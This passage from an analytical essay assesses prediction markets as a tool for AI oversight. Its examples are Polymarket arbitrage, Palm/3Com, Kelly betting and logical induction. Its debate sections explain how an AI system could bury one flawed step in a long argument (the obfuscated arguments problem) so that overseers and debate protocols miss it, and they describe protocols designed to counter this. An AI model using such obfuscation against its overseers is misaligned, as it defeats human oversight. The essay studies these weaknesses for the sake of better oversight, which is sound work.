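The evidence from basketball betting is much more favourable. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, examined 75 million snapshots of the offers on 173 games in February and March 2026. They looked for moments when a trader could buy both sides of the same contract for less than a dollar. Across 3,042 markets, they found seven usable cases, which lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. They excluded another 30 that appeared after games ended, when hardly anyone was still offering to trade.

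Inconsistencies between a team's contract to win and its contract to win by some margin were more common. Cheng and colleagues found 290, nearly all during play and mostly in the final minutes, when one basket can change several prices at once. The ones during play lasted a median of 16 seconds. The median return was about 1%, and in 77% of cases the displayed offers covered an average of only 14.8 contracts, on which a 1% profit is about 15 cents.

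These errors were clearly brief, but their measured durations are rough because the researchers could only check prices every 3.6 to 5.5 seconds. They counted each error as lasting until the next snapshot and missed any that began and ended between snapshots.

The difference from the wider Polymarket results makes sense if the effort of finding an error matters. Everyone knows that the prices of a contract's two sides should add up to a dollar. The relation between a win and a big win is the same in all 1,230 games of a regular season, so someone can write a program once and use it every night. Questions in an oversight market would more often be about a new program or a new argument, which the trader would have to study from scratch. They might also attract as little trading as the more obscure basketball contracts. Bets on who would win a game drew an average of $1.4 million, while bets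 on a single player's statistics drew $253.

All these studies also concern errors that logic alone can prove. Finding prices that are consistent but wrong usually takes more than comparing contracts.

### An argument with one bad step

An AI system can make an error expensive to find by burying it in a long argument. Suppose a false conclusion rests on 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong but looks like the others. Traders think there is an even chance that the argument contains such an error. A trader who checks steps until it knows the answer will need about 500 checks if there is an error and 1,000 if there isn't, or 750 on average. With b at 100 and the price at 0.50, knowing the answer is worth 69.3, so the search pays only if each check costs less than about 0.09.

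AI safety researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after it appeared in experiments with debate. In a recursive debate, one debater splits a claim into subclaims, the opponent chooses one to challenge, and they repeat this until a human can judge what is left. This should let a human check a huge argument by looking at one small piece, but only if the opponent can find the piece that is wrong.

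*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. Take a very large number that is the product of two primes. The Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that it is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of these statements is false. To identify the false one, the honest debater has to find a factor, which for a large enough number can take far more computing power than either debater has. If the honest debater guesses in each of six rounds, with ten subclaims per round, it has a one in a million chance of reaching the false statement.

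A market can sometimes avoid this problem. If contracts pay out according to ground truth, a trader whose Miller–Rabin test shows that a number is composite can sell the contract on "this number is prime" and collect later without finding a factor. But few claims have such a test, and without one, a trader may have no reason to suspect the conclusion. If a judge settles the contract after hearing arguments, the trader may also have to show where the error is, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

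### Making the prover find the mistake

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the honest side no longer has to locate the flaw. In their protocol, prover-estimator debate, an AI model called Alice (the prover) answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims. A second model, Bob (the estimator), gives probabilities for the subclaims. Alice then picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong for the next round.

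In each round, Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then breaks the claim down further, and Bob gives probabilities for the new pieces. The protocol draws a set of true-or-false answers at random from these probabilities and works out whether they would make the current claim true. Before any scaling, Alice's reward is:

direction × (result − Bob's earlier probability)

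The direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right", and the result is 1 for true and 0 for false. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

Bob acts as the market maker, and Alice earns the profit from buying or selling one contract per round at his price. As in Hubinger's scheme, each bet settles against the next set of predictions, except the last, which settles against human judgment. Later rounds pay more, so if Bob has been wrong all along, an honest Alice gains more by catching him at the end than she lost earlier. Alice also earns a small reward at the start if Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

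Now suppose Alice claims that the large number is prime and offers her ten ranges. Bob can say that exactly one contains a factor while giving each a 90% chance of containing none. Suppose also that the true answers decide the bet. If Alice picks a range and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Unless she can tell which range contains the factor, she can't profit from Bob's uncertainty, and he wins without finding the factor himself.

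Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can keep her reward low if she often answers wrongly. They build him by starting with uniform probabilities and adjusting them whenever Alice could tell them apart from the truth, and they show that this takes only a limited number of adjustments. Nobody could carry out this construction, because each step requires knowing the truth. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not whether training would find him.

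The computing Bob needs also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The claim that Bob needs only modestly more computing than Alice therefore applies when q is small and fixed.

### What stability demands

For an honest Alice to be able to win too, the protocol requires her argument to be stable: if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. The 2025 version defined stability in a way that made its main theorem incorrect, and a July 2026 revision fixed the definition and the proof.

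Suppose a conclusion is true if most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. Flaws in a quarter of those favourable studies would be needed to overturn the conclusion, because they would reduce the favourable share to half. The chance that the conclusion is wrong is therefore at most four times the chance that each study is flawed, so ρ is 4. If 50 studies out of 99 are favourable, a single flaw among the 50 overturns the majority, and ρ is 50.

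When an argument depends on every step, its ρ equals the number of steps. Examples include a long mathematical proof and a case for a program's safety that requires every function to be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to computer-checked proofs. For software, they suggest that Alice supply enough tests to show that the code is probably correct, even if some of the tests are weak evidence.

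To protect the overseer from false claims, the protocol rejects Alice's answer if she can find only unstable arguments, even when the answer is true. An ordinary market has no such rule, so people can trade on unstable arguments, and the price stays where it is when they stop trading.

### Checking a random piece

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol. Alice again splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim for the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the remaining claim.

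Bob can pick a subclaim at random, so he doesn't need to know where the error is. Suppose Alice says that 66 out of 99 papers support a claim, and that the claim is true if a majority do. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he finds an error about a quarter of the time. In other kinds of argument, Bob may need to pick some subclaims more often than others, and Li and colleagues show how to calculate the probabilities. His chance of picking a false subclaim is always at least 1/ρ.

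Over d rounds, his chance of following an error all the way down is at least 1/ρ^d. With a ρ of 4 and three rounds, this is one in 64, so just under 300 repetitions give a 99% chance of catching a false claim. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, checking every branch would require checking 970,299 final subclaims.

The rule against sensitive arguments also deals with the prime number trick. The claim that none of ten ranges contains a factor is false if even one of them does, so ρ is 10. If the limit is 4, Bob can object and win.

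Li and colleagues' protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Prover-estimator debate rewards honesty on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's. In the new protocol, the guarantee covers each individual claim, and following the rules honestly is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. An oversight market has no comparable guarantee, because someone has to decide that the search is worth its cost. Li and colleagues' rules specify how Bob searches and how many times, so the overseer can calculate beforehand how much effort the search will take. However, the theorems concern idealized debaters, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to future experiments to determine how to train language models on such rules.

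### What cheap AI search changes

One reply, in line with the prediction in the paper on Operator, is that AI traders will make searching so cheap that the problem disappears. Grossman and Stiglitz's model supports this up to a point, since cheaper information makes prices more informative. Both broad Polymarket studies used automated analysis of contract texts to find relations that people would have taken far longer to find. If a model can check a step of an argument for 0.01, the 1,000-step search above costs 7.5 on average and is easily profitable.

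Making each check cheaper doesn't reduce the number of checks needed, though. Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that can learn what a human would judge only by asking one question at a time needs on the order of ρ^d queries to find the flawed subclaim, where d is the number of levels in the argument. If ρ is 4, two more levels multiply the number of queries by 16, which more than cancels a tenfold fall in the cost of each one. The system being checked can also use cheap computing to write longer arguments. Some checks will stay expensive because they need a laboratory experiment or a human expert's time.

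Keeping prices consistent has a similar difficulty. In principle, a market maker could do this itself, so that nobody has to search for contradictions. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes a form of Hanson's rule that maintains a single set of probabilities for every outcome and lets traders bet on combinations such as "A or B". But 30 yes-or-no claims can have more than a billion joint outcomes, and *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (2016) notes that exact pricing is NP-hard or worse even in the simplest such markets. As far as anyone knows, the computing needed in the worst cases therefore grows exponentially with the number of claims. As a compromise, the paper's own market maker removes contradictions periodically.

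AI traders may also introduce contradictions of their own. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asked models for the probabilities that stock returns would fall in various ranges and combinations of ranges, then calculated the guaranteed profit from betting against their answers. Such profits were common and often sizable. They were larger when the forecasts had many logical connections, even for models that were fairly consistent on simpler tasks.

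Competition can shrink the reward as well. Once a trader has corrected the price, others who did the same search have nothing left to correct. If 100 identical models look for the error in the running example and each is equally likely to trade first, the expected reward per model falls from 36.8 to about 0.37. A search that costs 1 would be very profitable for one model searching alone, but it loses money on average when all 100 search.

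## Visible errors that no available trade removes

Sometimes an error takes no effort to find. In March 2000, newspapers explained a mistake in the share prices of two American technology companies the day after it appeared, but it lasted for just over two months because the second premise, that a trade against the error exists, was false.

### Palm and 3Com

*Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) describes the case of 3Com, a maker of computer networking equipment that owned Palm, a maker of handheld computers. On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm to the public. It said it would give the rest to its own shareholders by the end of the year, at a rate of 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Anyone who bought a 3Com share was therefore buying 1.525 Palm shares plus part of a profitable business that held more than $10 a share in cash and securities. Since a share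 can't be worth less than nothing, a 3Com share should have cost at least 1.525 times as much as a Palm share.

Palm closed its first day at $95.06, so a 3Com share should have cost at least $145. It closed at $81.81, down from $104.13 the day before. At these prices, everything 3Com owned apart from Palm was worth minus $63 a share, or about minus $22 billion in total.

The obvious response was to buy 3Com and short Palm, which means borrowing Palm shares, selling them, and returning the same number later. An investor who bought 100 shares of 3Com and shorted 152.5 of Palm would have paid $8,181 for the 3Com shares and received $14,497 for the Palm shares. When 3Com distributed its Palm shares, the investor could have returned those to the lender and kept the 3Com shares.

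But hardly anyone could borrow Palm shares. Share lending has no central market, so a short seller has to find a willing lender. Brokers and institutions usually agree not to lend a newly listed company's shares at first. Individual investors held many of the Palm shares in accounts that were not set up for lending. 3Com could not lend its 95% because it had not registered those shares for public trading.

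The supply grew slowly. At the first monthly count, short sellers had sold 19% of the publicly traded Palm shares, and a month later they had sold 45%. The figure peaked at 148% in July, which is possible because whoever buys a borrowed share can lend it out again. The gap between the two companies' prices narrowed as short selling increased.

Borrowing was also expensive. Lenders charged up to 35% a year for Palm shares in July, and option prices suggest that the full cost of shorting was much higher in March. With Palm at $55.25, an investor could use options to replicate a short sale lasting until November, but only at a price of $39.12, or 29% less. Lamont and Thaler attribute the difference between this discount and the lending fees to other costs, such as the search for a lender and the risk that the lender would want the shares back early.

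The implied value of the rest of 3Com stayed negative for 47 trading days and turned positive when the company announced the date of the handover. Palm was an extreme case, but six of 18 similar sales between 1996 and 2000 produced prices that were clearly impossible in the same way. The market was efficient in the sense that few people could have made money from these errors, but its prices were still wrong.

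In *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024) argue that the prices of Palm and 3Com shares were not wrong. The owner of a Palm share could earn fees by lending it, at rates of about 25% a year from mid-April and about 50% after 8 May. The Palm shares held inside 3Com earned no fees, so they were worth less. Investors also couldn't be sure that 3Com would hand them over, since the prices never converged in 30% of 84 comparable cases. After subtracting the expected fees, Cherkes and colleagues find that the rest of 3Com had a positive value on nearly every day from mid-March. Their account also explains why Palm fell by almost 10% and 3Com rose by more than 10% the day after 3Com announced, on the evening of 8 May, that it would hand over the shares early. The announcement left Palm shares less time to earn fees.

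But somebody always has to own the shares without lending them, because every borrowed share ends up with a buyer. Cherkes and colleagues can explain this choice as rational only by assuming fairly pessimistic beliefs. In their example for 21 March, the buyers of Palm think there is a 30% chance that the handover will fail, and that failure would destroy 57% of the value. Anyone who took Palm's share price as an estimate of what the company was worth got too high a figure, whether the excess was a mistake or the value of the lending fees.

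### When nobody can bet against a claim

Gromb and Vayanos (2010), in *Limits of Arbitrage*, work out how large such a gap can get. Suppose two assets have the same payoff, worth d on average, and shorting one of them costs c per share. Overeager buyers can push that asset's price up to d + c without giving traders a reason to bring it down. The problem is one-sided because if overeager sellers push the price below d, traders can correct it by buying, which doesn't require them to borrow anything.

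If shorting is impossible, people who think the price is too high can only stay away. Edward Miller argued in 1977 that the price then reflects the views of the most optimistic investors. As Gromb and Vayanos recount, Harrison and Kreps showed a year later that the price can go even higher, because buyers hope to resell to somebody more optimistic. Diamond and Verrecchia found in 1987 that there is no overpricing if investors disagree only because they have different private evidence, since they all know that some bad news is missing from the price and allow for it.

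Hanson's rule avoids the limit on short selling that kept Palm's price up. The automated market maker sells No contracts as readily as Yes contracts, so nobody has to borrow to bet against a claim. An oversight market would have a similar limit only if its designers imposed one, for instance by letting models stake points on claims they endorse but not against claims they doubt.

Suppose ten models examine a program under such a rule, and the price of "the program is safe" opens at 0.50. Nine find no reason to change it, while the tenth misreads a function and believes 0.95. If the tenth has enough points, it pushes the price to 0.95, and the other nine can't push it back. However many models take part, the price can only rise, and it ends at the highest belief among those with enough points. An overseer could try to correct for this, as Diamond and Verrecchia's investors do, but would need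 to know how many models had looked at the claim and decided not to buy, which can't be read from the price.

Consultancy has a similar gap, because no rival earns anything by opposing the model's answer. Hubinger's adversary can argue for or against a claim, but it can't bet that the human H will turn out to be wrong. If it has true evidence that doesn't persuade H, and M correctly predicts this, the adversary earns nothing from the evidence. In a market that settles on ground truth, a trader with the same evidence could buy the contract and profit when it settles.

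### An exchange that works in one direction

Even where traders can take both sides, they may have to wait until settlement to collect the profit from a correct position. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* examines a Polymarket rule that solves this problem for one kind of error but not for the opposite error.

When exactly one of several candidates will win, Polymarket runs a separate yes-or-no market on each. With three candidates, A, B and C, a No contract on A plus a No contract on B pays $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins. One dollar plus a Yes contract on C pays the same. Since November 2023, a program called the NegRisk Adapter has let traders exchange the first bundle for the second before the result is known. More generally, it accepts No contracts on any k of the candidates and returns k − 1 dollars plus a Yes contract on each of the others. It does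 not allow the reverse exchange.

Suppose the three No contracts cost 0.60 each. Together they cost 1.80 and must pay 2, because two of the candidates will lose. The adapter pays the 2 immediately, so a trader who buys all three can collect the 0.20 profit right away. If the three Yes contracts instead cost 0.30 each, together they cost 0.90 and must pay 1, but the trader has to hold them until settlement to collect the 0.10 profit.

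To measure how often such errors occurred, the researchers reconstructed Polymarket's order books, the lists of offers to buy and sell, for sampled hours between 14 April and 19 May 2026. After every change in the offers, they calculated whether a trader could profit after fees at the prices and quantities available. An episode began when a profit became possible and ended when it disappeared. They counted 2,098 episodes in which Yes contracts were too cheap, an error the adapter can't handle, and only 36 episodes of the opposite error, which it can.

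Of the 624 episodes in the duration analysis, 366 were present at both the start and the end of a sampled hour and so lasted at least 50 minutes. Among episodes with known start and end times, the median duration was 16 seconds on the Yes side and 8 seconds on the No side, but the No-side figure comes from five episodes, which the researchers consider too few for a reliable comparison. They also note that an episode can end without anyone trading on it.

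A separate analysis estimates that traders actually made $1.118 million in profit, based on 259 million trades in 32,702 events up to the end of 2025 and a smaller set from Polymarket's early years. They made 97% of this by using the adapter and only about $32,000 by collecting a complete set of contracts and waiting. These figures are consistent with the episode counts if traders remove the convertible errors almost as soon as they appear. The typical profit per conversion also fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to about 8 cents by early 2026, as one would expect if more traders were competing for it.

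The profit figures depend on strict definitions. The researchers counted a conversion only if the trader had acquired the contracts no more than about ten seconds earlier, and a complete set only if the trader had assembled it within ten minutes. For the year that Saguillo and colleagues studied, the strict definitions give $291,424, while Saguillo and colleagues' looser method gave about $29 million from trades among mutually exclusive outcomes. The researchers also left out a suspicious $381,748 that three accounts made in seven minutes. They can't explain why traders sometimes held complete sets of No contracts to settlement when the adapter would have paid them immediately.

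None of this proves that the adapter caused the difference between the two sides. In Polymarket's early years, before the adapter existed, the two kinds of error were about equally common, which suggests that Yes contracts don't naturally tend to be too cheap. But the platform then had a different trading system, less trading and different events, and the researchers present the comparison as only descriptive. The contrast within 2026 is more informative because the platform, events and period are the same on both sides. It is also very large, and waiting could plausibly explain it, since a buyer who has to wait for settlement will pay less than the full value.

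### Three prices for one program

An oversight market might price "module A is safe" at 0.90, "module B is safe" at 0.90, and "the code is safe" at 0.60, where the code consists of these two modules and is safe exactly when both of them are. The probability that two claims are both true can't be higher than either claim's own probability or lower than the sum of their probabilities minus 1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) includes this rule among the ten it tests. Here the minimum is 0.80, so the price of 0.60 contradicts the other two.

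A trader can buy Yes on the code for 0.60 and No on each module for 0.10, a total of 0.80. If both modules are safe, the Yes contract pays 1. If one module is unsafe, the No contract on it pays 1. If both are unsafe, the two No contracts pay 2. The bundle is therefore worth as much as one dollar plus a contract that pays 1 if both modules are unsafe.

Suppose each contract has its own automated market maker with b set to 100. Each purchase raises the price of the next bundle. After 45.3 bundles, the code is priced at 0.70 and each module at 0.85, so the contradiction is gone. By then the trader has spent 40.7 and will receive at least 45.3.

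Without an exchange rule, the trader has to wait for settlement. If that takes a year and the trader could earn 15% elsewhere, it will stop buying once a bundle costs 0.87. The code is then priced at about 0.64 and each module at about 0.88, but the module prices imply that the code should be priced at 0.77 or more. Everyone can see that these prices contradict each other, but no trader has a reason to correct them.

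If a rule lets traders swap the bundle for its equivalent at any time, the trader gets its dollar back immediately, so the delay no longer matters. It also needs much less capital. With $10, it can buy 12 bundles, exchange them for $12, and repeat until the prices agree.

As with any riskless trade, this makes the prices consistent but not necessarily correct. The final prices depend only on the opening prices and the three values of b, not on whether the original mistake was about the code or the modules. Paleka and colleagues found something similar when they adjusted language models' forecasts to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not on other rules, and they became no more accurate. Without any adjustment, however, models with fewer contradictions tended to forecast better. An overseer who sees contradictory prices therefore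 has some reason to trust all of them less, and might learn more by having someone inspect the code than by waiting for traders to remove the contradiction.

### What it takes to make bundles exchangeable

The Polymarket researchers built a prototype that performs the missing exchange. It uses about 63,000 more units of gas (the measure by which a blockchain charges for computation) than the existing conversion, whether an event has 5 outcomes or 196. This increases gas use by about 10% with 5 outcomes and 0.25% with 196. Both conversions get expensive when there are many outcomes, rising from roughly 0.7 million units with 5 to 25 million with 196.

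The list of outcomes also has to be final. Polymarket's events can include placeholders for later additions, such as new candidates. A No contract on an unused placeholder is worth a dollar because the placeholder can't win, so an exchange that handed out these contracts would be giving away money it didn't have. An oversight market would have the same problem with a program whose developers might still add a module.

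Other platforms free up traders' money in different ways. On Hyperliquid, traders can reproduce the missing exchange by combining several smaller operations, but they need extra cash during the process and may be exposed to risk. Kalshi returns the part of a trader's deposit that their positions no longer require. This gives the trader no new contracts to sell, and it may restrict later sales of the existing ones.

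Exchange rules can partly replace a single market maker for all the related claims when that market maker would need too much computation. They need less because the operator can add them one at a time for the relations that matter most.

The operator has to be certain that the bundles are equivalent, which can be hard to establish. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, compared more than 100,000 events on ten prediction platforms and found that about 6% had a matching or logically related market elsewhere. Traders can't cancel a position on one platform against its equivalent on another, and prices typically differed by 2 to 4% after trading costs, even in the busiest markets. Making such contracts exchangeable would presumably narrow these gaps, but some apparent matches are false. Kalshi and Polymarket both ran markets on the highest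 temperature in New York City, but Kalshi used the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket used the one at LaGuardia Airport, which often records a different temperature. The study's language-model software and human checker both misclassified this pair.

For the 2024 US presidential election, Polymarket's contract on Donald Trump depended on media organizations declaring him the winner, while Kalshi's depended on his inauguration. The prices differed by about 3 cents on average before election night and at times by as much as 7. Most of that gap was probably an error, but a small part could have reflected the chance that a declared winner would never take office. A rule that treated the contracts as identical would have removed that part along with the error.

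The program example has the same problem. Two modules can be safe separately but unsafe together, for instance if each relies on the other to check a password. Prices of 0.90 for each module and 0.60 for the code might then be correct. If this flaw exists, the bundle pays nothing, but the exchange would still give a dollar for it. Traders would therefore buy Yes on the code even if they knew about the flaw, pushing its price from a correct 0.60 to 0.70. Each time better-informed traders moved the prices back, others could repeat the trade at the operator's expense.

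## Too little stake to move the price

The trader in the running example put 160.9 at risk to move the price of "the program is safe" from 0.50 to 0.90. A trader with the same evidence but only 50 to spend can move it only to about 0.70, so the third premise, that the informed trader has enough stake, is false.

### How far a budget goes

A trader can't put more at risk than its budget, B. Under Hanson's rule, the highest price it can reach from p is therefore:

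p′ = 1 − (1−p)e^(−B/b)

A trader who moves the price from 0.50 to 0.90 risks b ln 5, or 1.61b. A trader with a budget of 0.5b can close 39% of the gap between the current price and 1, which moves the price from 0.50 to 0.70. A second trader with the same budget and belief could then move it to 0.82, a third to 0.89, and a fourth to 0.90.

The sponsor could set b at 31 instead of 100, and a trader could then move the price to 0.90 with a stake of 50. But the expected profit from the correction would fall from 36.8 to 11.4, so fewer traders would examine the code. If b is about 1,360, the value that made a search costing 500 worthwhile, a trader must risk 2,189 to move the price to 0.90.

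A small budget also gives a trader less reason to look for evidence. The trader with 50 can expect to earn 24.9 from its evidence, so it won't examine the code if that costs 30, although a richer trader would. *Why prediction markets work* (Siemroth, 2014) models this link. Wealthier traders have more reason to gather information and their trades move the price further, so a few of them can bring it close to the truth. Unequal stakes can therefore help if the rich traders are able to find the errors.

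Moving a price away from near-certainty takes less money. A trader who finds a flaw when the price is 0.99 can lower the price to 0.60 by spending 50 on No contracts. For the rare flaws that most worry an overseer, the cost of the search is therefore a bigger obstacle than the size of the stake.

### Betting a fraction of wealth

These figures assume that the trader spends everything it has, which would bankrupt it one time in ten even if 0.90 is right. Gamblers who expect to bet many times often use the Kelly criterion instead. If the price is m and the bettor's belief p is higher, it says to stake this fraction of one's wealth on Yes:

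(p − m)/(1 − m)

If p is lower than m, the bettor stakes (m − p)/m on No. Someone who believes the probability is 0.90 and can buy at a fixed price of 0.50 stakes 80% of their wealth. This rule maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth and, in the long run, makes wealth grow faster than any other rule does. With Hanson's market maker, whose price rises as the trader buys, a Kelly bettor with 50 would stop at about 0.65 rather than 0.70.

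Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, work out the price when everyone bets this way. Their market has no market maker, and traders treat the price as given. A trader with belief pᵢ and a share wᵢ of total wealth wants wᵢ(pᵢ − m)/(m(1 − m)) contracts, where a negative number means No contracts. Demand for the two sides balances when these numbers add up to zero, which happens at:

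m = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

In the simplest model of Wolfers and Zitzewitz, the price is the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Suppose an informed trader with 1% of the wealth puts the probability of an event at 0.70, and a crowd with the other 99% puts it at 0.50. The informed trader stakes 40% of its wealth but raises the price only from 0.50 to 0.502.

Many bettors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount, to be safe. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to betting the full Kelly amount on a belief between the bettor's own and the market's. The price then weights each trader's belief by their wealth multiplied by that fraction. An accurate but cautious model therefore has less influence on the price than an overconfident one with the same wealth.

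### Letting accurate traders get rich

A 1% share of the wealth need not be permanent. The market selection hypothesis holds that accurate traders take money from inaccurate ones until prices reflect accurate beliefs. If traders are Kelly bettors, settlement multiplies each trader's wealth by pᵢ/m if the claim is true and by (1−pᵢ)/(1−m) if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of a hypothesis by the same factors, so the market updates like a single Bayesian reasoner, with each trader as a hypothesis and the trader's share of wealth as its probability.

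Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth and bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 0.50. Their estimates of that probability were spread between 0 and 1 and never changed, but the price closely followed the proportion of times the event had happened so far. After it had happened 10 times out of 15, the richest bettors were those whose estimates were about two thirds. When the bettors staked only a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept fluctuating, as if older results gradually counted for less.

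They also prove a limit on the market's total log loss. A forecast's log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Over any number of questions, the market's total exceeds any given trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the wealth. The limit is 4.6 for a trader who starts with 1%, and it holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

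This is a strong result, but it limits only the market's total excess loss. Suppose the informed trader gives a claim a probability of 0.90, the market prices it at 0.01, and it proves true. That mistake adds ln 90, or about 4.5, to the excess loss, which the guarantee allows. An overseer who relied on that price would be misled, even if the market had a good record on other questions.

### How many settlements it takes

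Return to the informed trader with 1% of the wealth, and suppose its belief of 0.70 is the true probability on every question. The ratio of its wealth to the crowd's grows by a factor of 1.4 when the claim is true and shrinks by a factor of 0.6 when it is false. The average change in the logarithm of this ratio is:

0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6 = 0.082

The ratio of the informed trader's wealth to the crowd's starts at 1 to 99, so its logarithm has to rise by ln 99, or 4.6 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits), before the trader holds half the wealth. That takes about 56 settlements, and even then the price is only 0.60. Reaching 0.69 takes about 92. About one time in twenty, bad luck will leave the trader poorer relative to the crowd after 56 settlements than it was at the start.

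The table shows how many settlements the trader needs to reach half the wealth, given the size of the crowd's error and the trader's initial share. The crowd always puts the probability at 0.50.

| True probability, known to the informed trader | Starts with 10% of wealth | Starts with 1% | Starts with 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 439 | 917 | 1,839 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 56 | 112 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 12 | 25 |

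Starting with a small share of the wealth delays a trader much less than having only a small advantage in accuracy, because wealth grows by multiplication. Cutting the initial share from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the time the trader needs to move the price.

This calculation assumes that the crowd never learns. If the crowd noticed its losses or took the price as evidence, the error would shrink sooner. But the calculation also assumes that the informed trader has the same advantage on every question. A model that finds one serious flaw in one program may have no advantage on the next fifty, in which case it never accumulates enough stake to move the price on the flaw it found.

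### When selection favours the wrong trader

An accurate trader who bets badly can still go broke. A trader who correctly puts the probability of each event at 0.70, and stakes everything each time at a price of 0.50, has less than a 3% chance of having any money left after ten settlements. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that a Kelly bettor with a worse forecasting record can end up with the money of a better forecaster who bets some other way. They suggest that markets offer Kelly betting as an explicit option. This would matter for AI traders, since training a model to maximize its expected points on each question encourages it to bet everything.

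Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed that when all traders save by the same rule, those who maximize expected log wealth eventually own everything, but if no one maximizes it, inaccurate traders may prosper. Building on this, Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, found that accurate traders do win when people choose how much to save and are equally patient.

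Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show how much depends on that last condition. In complete markets, where people can trade on every possible outcome, only patience and beliefs determine who survives. In a companion paper, Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine the two in a survival index:

ln β − (divergence of the true probabilities from the trader's beliefs)

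Here β measures patience. In the main example, it is also the fraction of wealth a trader keeps invested each period instead of consuming. Any trader whose index is below the highest eventually loses everything.

Suppose the true probability is 0.70. One trader knows this and keeps 99% of its wealth invested each period, so its index is −0.0101. Another believes it is 0.64 and keeps 99.9% invested, so its index is −0.0090. Because the second trader's index is higher, it eventually owns everything, and the price converges to 0.64. An AI trader that pays for its own computing out of its stake is in much the same position as a trader that consumes part of its wealth. If careful checking costs 1% of a trader's wealth per question and guessing costs 0.1%, the guesser can end up with all the wealth.

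Blume and Easley show that selection can fail altogether when markets are incomplete. In one of their examples, an overly optimistic trader saves too much and comes to dominate. An oversight market would be very incomplete, since it would have contracts on only a few of the claims that matter.

Even when selection works, it makes the market only as good as its best trader. Suppose the true probability is 0.50 and two equally patient traders believe 0.30 and 0.65. The simple average of their beliefs is 0.475, which is close to the truth. But selection gives all the money to the second trader, whose belief diverges less from the true probability, and the price goes to 0.65. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* identifies a general conflict between selection and averaging, because opposite biases can't cancel out once one trader has lost all influence. If the two traders instead believe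 0.30 and 0.70, they are equally wrong, so neither ends up with all the money. *The Market Organism* shows that the price then never settles and keeps returning close to each of their beliefs.

### Logical induction

The guarantee for Kelly bettors compares the market with a fixed list of traders. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proves a much stronger theorem that covers every strategy a reasonably fast program could follow. The paper describes a market in contracts on mathematical statements. A slow but reliable process publishes new theorems each day, and the prices are meant to be sensible long before a proof appears.

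Each trader is a computer program that reads the price history each day and specifies how much it will buy or sell at any price the market might set. Its running time can grow no faster than some polynomial in the number of days. Its orders must also vary continuously with the price, because otherwise some statements would have no workable price. One example is a statement that its own price is below 0.50. Traders who could switch abruptly would all buy it below 0.50 and all sell it at 0.50 or above.

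A trader exploits the market if its possible profits are unlimited while its possible losses are not. Garrabrant and colleagues calculate these profits and losses by valuing the trader's contracts in every way that the published theorems still allow. They define a logical inductor as a market that no such program can exploit, and they give an algorithm that produces one.

The limit on losses is essential because, without it, unlimited profits don't show that the odds were wrong. A gambler with unlimited credit can bet a dollar on a fair coin, double the bet after every loss, and come out one dollar ahead each time he wins. He can repeat this for unlimited profit even though the odds are fair.

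The algorithm also depends on the limit. It combines all the programs into one fund and sets each day's prices so that the fund can gain at most half a dollar on the first day, a quarter on the second, and so on, for a total of less than a dollar. If one program could lose without limit, its losses might cancel the gains another made from a real error in the prices, and the fund's total wouldn't reveal the error. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore run each program with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give program number k with budget B a weight of 2^(−k−B), so that all the programs together can lose no more than $2. If any program could then make unlimited profits, the fund could too, however small that program's weight. Because the fund's gains are capped, no program can make unlimited profits.

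It follows that the price of every statement converges. If a price kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60 forever, a simple program could buy one contract at the low price, sell it at the high one, and repeat. It would make unlimited profits without ever holding more than one contract. Similar arguments show that the price of anything provable goes to 1, the price of anything refutable goes to 0, and the final prices are consistent with each other.

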